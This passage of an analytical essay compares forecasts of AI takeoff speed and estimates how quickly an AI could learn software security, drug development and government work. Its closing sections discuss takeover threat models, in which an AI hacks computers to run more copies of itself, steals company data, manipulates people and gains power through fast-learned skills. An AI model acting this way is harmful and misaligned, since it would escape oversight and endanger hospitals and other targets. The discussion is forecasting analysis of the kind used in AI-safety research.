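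Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, tries to make the objection more exact. He starts from Bostrom's fraction, optimization power divided by recalcitrance, and supposes that both grow with the system's intelligence, I:

rate of improvement = (a × I + b) ÷ (c × I + d)

Here a, b, c and d are positive constants. If c were zero, improvement would get no harder and intelligence would grow exponentially. Because c is positive, the rate levels off at a ÷ c as I grows, so growth is steady instead of explosive.

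Benthall then identifies four ways a system could get better at prediction. It could calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are perfect. It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It could start with better prior assumptions, but he says it has no intelligent way to choose them before seeing data. Or it could get better data, which depends on its surroundings. He concludes that a system wouldn't improve very much by rewriting its own software.

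His treatment of prior assumptions is the weak point. AI researchers improve these all the time, by trying different network designs on many tasks and keeping the ones that learn fastest. A system that does AI research could do the same. Limits on accuracy and speed exist, but they may be far above anything that exists today. That leaves his point about data, and he says the argument isn't decisive.

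Amodei's view lies between these. His 2024 essay lists five things that can limit the benefits of intelligence: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, restrictions people impose, and the laws of physics. He rejects both the idea that AI could transform the world in days and the idea that these limits would keep it from mattering much. He expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. According to Reed, Patel has since pressed him on whether training on many separate tasks produces general ability. Amodei compared it to the early days of training on text, when models began to generalise once the text was broad enough, but Reed finds the analogy weak.

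Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the effects to take decades. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them. Factories gained little from electricity for about 40 years because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous have good reasons to adopt new tools even more slowly. One widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it in a hospital.

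In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of points on which they agreed with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, including that a strong general AI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon. Their forecast of slow change therefore depends partly on such a system not arriving soon. The history of electricity is less informative about a machine that could redesign the factory itself, though the factory's owner would still have to agree to the changes.

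Patel thinks widespread use could make AI superhuman. Reed credits him with the idea of a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which copies of one system would learn on the job in many parts of the economy and combine what they learned. Today's copies mostly can't do this. If they could, a million of them would gain more than 80,000 years of experience every month, though they would still see at most a month of any slow process. Patel doesn't expect a sudden end to human work, and in 2026 he offered to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

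| Forecast by | What would happen | How long it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Sotala | An AI system becomes a major power | Days or weeks are plausible |
| Forethought | AI learns to do most work in competitive industries | Within a year of an intelligence explosion |
| Amodei | Biology advances by 50 to 100 years | 5 to 10 years |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI transforms the economy and society | Decades |

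These forecasts range from nearly fast to slow on Bostrom's scale, but they are about different events, so more than one could be right. A system could become a major power within weeks of reaching some level of ability, while most hospitals kept working as before for years.

### Software security, drugs and a government department

The time budget shows how differently one system could advance in three kinds of work. Suppose that learning each skill takes ten rounds. The thinking and testing times below are rough illustrations:

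- In software security, a person spends three days looking for a flaw in a program, then ten minutes testing whether an attack works.
- In drug development, a team spends a year designing a drug and six years testing it.
- In a government department, officials spend three months planning a reform and wait two years to see whether it helped.

| Skill | People, 10 rounds | Thinking 1,000 times faster, 10 rounds | Thinking 1,000 times faster, 2 rounds |
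|---|---|---|---|
| Software security | 30 days | 2.4 hours | 29 minutes |
| Drug development | 70 years | 60 years | 12 years |
| Running a government department | 22.5 years | 20 years | 4 years |

Faster thinking makes learning about 300 times faster in security, but only 1.2 times faster in drug development and 1.1 times faster in government. Cutting the rounds from ten to two makes learning in all three another five times faster.

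Security is close to an ideal subject for a machine to learn. Much of the world's software is available to download, an attack on a test computer either works or doesn't, and thousands of copies of an AI can practise at once. In 2016, Sotala named security, along with mathematics, as a field that AI could master mostly without outside interaction. Forethought expects companies to train their research systems on security tasks because the skill carries over to AI research. Attacking a live network is harder to practise, because the attacker may not know what software is running there and a failed attempt can alert the defenders.

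Ten rounds is a reasonable starting point for drugs, because about nine in ten that enter human trials fail, and a company that tested one at a time would need ten attempts on average for one success. If the failures were independent, testing 22 drugs at once would give the company a 90% chance of at least one success in a single round. A learner that chose drugs with a 50% chance of success would need two attempts on average, testing one at a time.

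Amodei's forecast amounts to a tenfold speedup, which would reduce the 70 years in the table to 7. Faster thinking alone can't achieve that, and cutting the rounds to two still leaves 12 years, so each test would also have to shrink to about three and a half years. Better drugs would help, since Amodei points out that trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work. Detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 1,600 people per group, while detecting one five times as large takes about 63. Groups that small are much quicker to recruit, but the trial would miss rare side effects, and a month of testing couldn't show whether the drug was safe to take for five years.

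Running a government department may be the hardest of the three to learn, even though its tests take less time than a drug's. When unemployment falls after a reform, the cause may be the reform or a growing economy, and politicians may disagree about whether the reform succeeded even if they agree on the figures. The country has only one such department, so a learner can't try a hundred versions of it at once. It could try different policies in different regions and read the records of similar departments abroad, but those departments work under different laws. Better judgement might eliminate fewer rounds here than in drug development, because the lessons of each round are so unclear.

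"Running a department" also covers many skills, which an AI system could learn at very different speeds. It could find out within a day whether it had processed a benefit claim correctly. It would need longer to learn which managers give honest reports, and longer still to learn whether a new school curriculum worked. The system could therefore do most of a department's paperwork well before anyone had reason to trust it with the department's decisions.

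The three also differ in whose permission a learner needs. Someone has to appoint the head of a department, and the staff have to cooperate. A regulator has to approve a drug trial, and patients have to volunteer. An attacker looking for flaws in downloaded software needs nobody's consent.

### What a few fast skills could do

Sotala argues that an AI could concentrate on the skills that were quickest to learn and might get enough power from those alone. Benthall's paper gives Bostrom's list of the skills that would most help an AI during a takeoff: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Hacking and parts of AI research have tests that take minutes, and simple persuasion can be tested in a conversation. Strategy against other powerful groups and most technology research would come later, because their results take months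 or years to appear.

Skills that a system learns quickly could also help it learn slower ones. A system that was very good at security could steal the company data that Forethought worries about, or take over computers to run more copies of itself. A system that was good at making money could pay for laboratories. But neither skill would shorten a six-year drug trial, and stolen data can't include results that nobody has measured yet.

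Reed expects a system fresh from the data centre to fail in the real world, and this is most convincing for ambitious plans. A system would need many of the slow skills to govern a country or defeat an army, and its opponents would have time to respond. Causing damage requires much less, since a system that had learned only to break into computers could shut down a hospital's network without knowing any medicine.

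Defenders could use the same skill to find flaws before attackers did. They might find and fix thousands in a day, but each hospital would still have to install the patches, check that its equipment worked with them and perhaps restart machines that patients depend on. An attacker could study a published patch to learn what the flaw was, then attack the hospitals that hadn't installed it.
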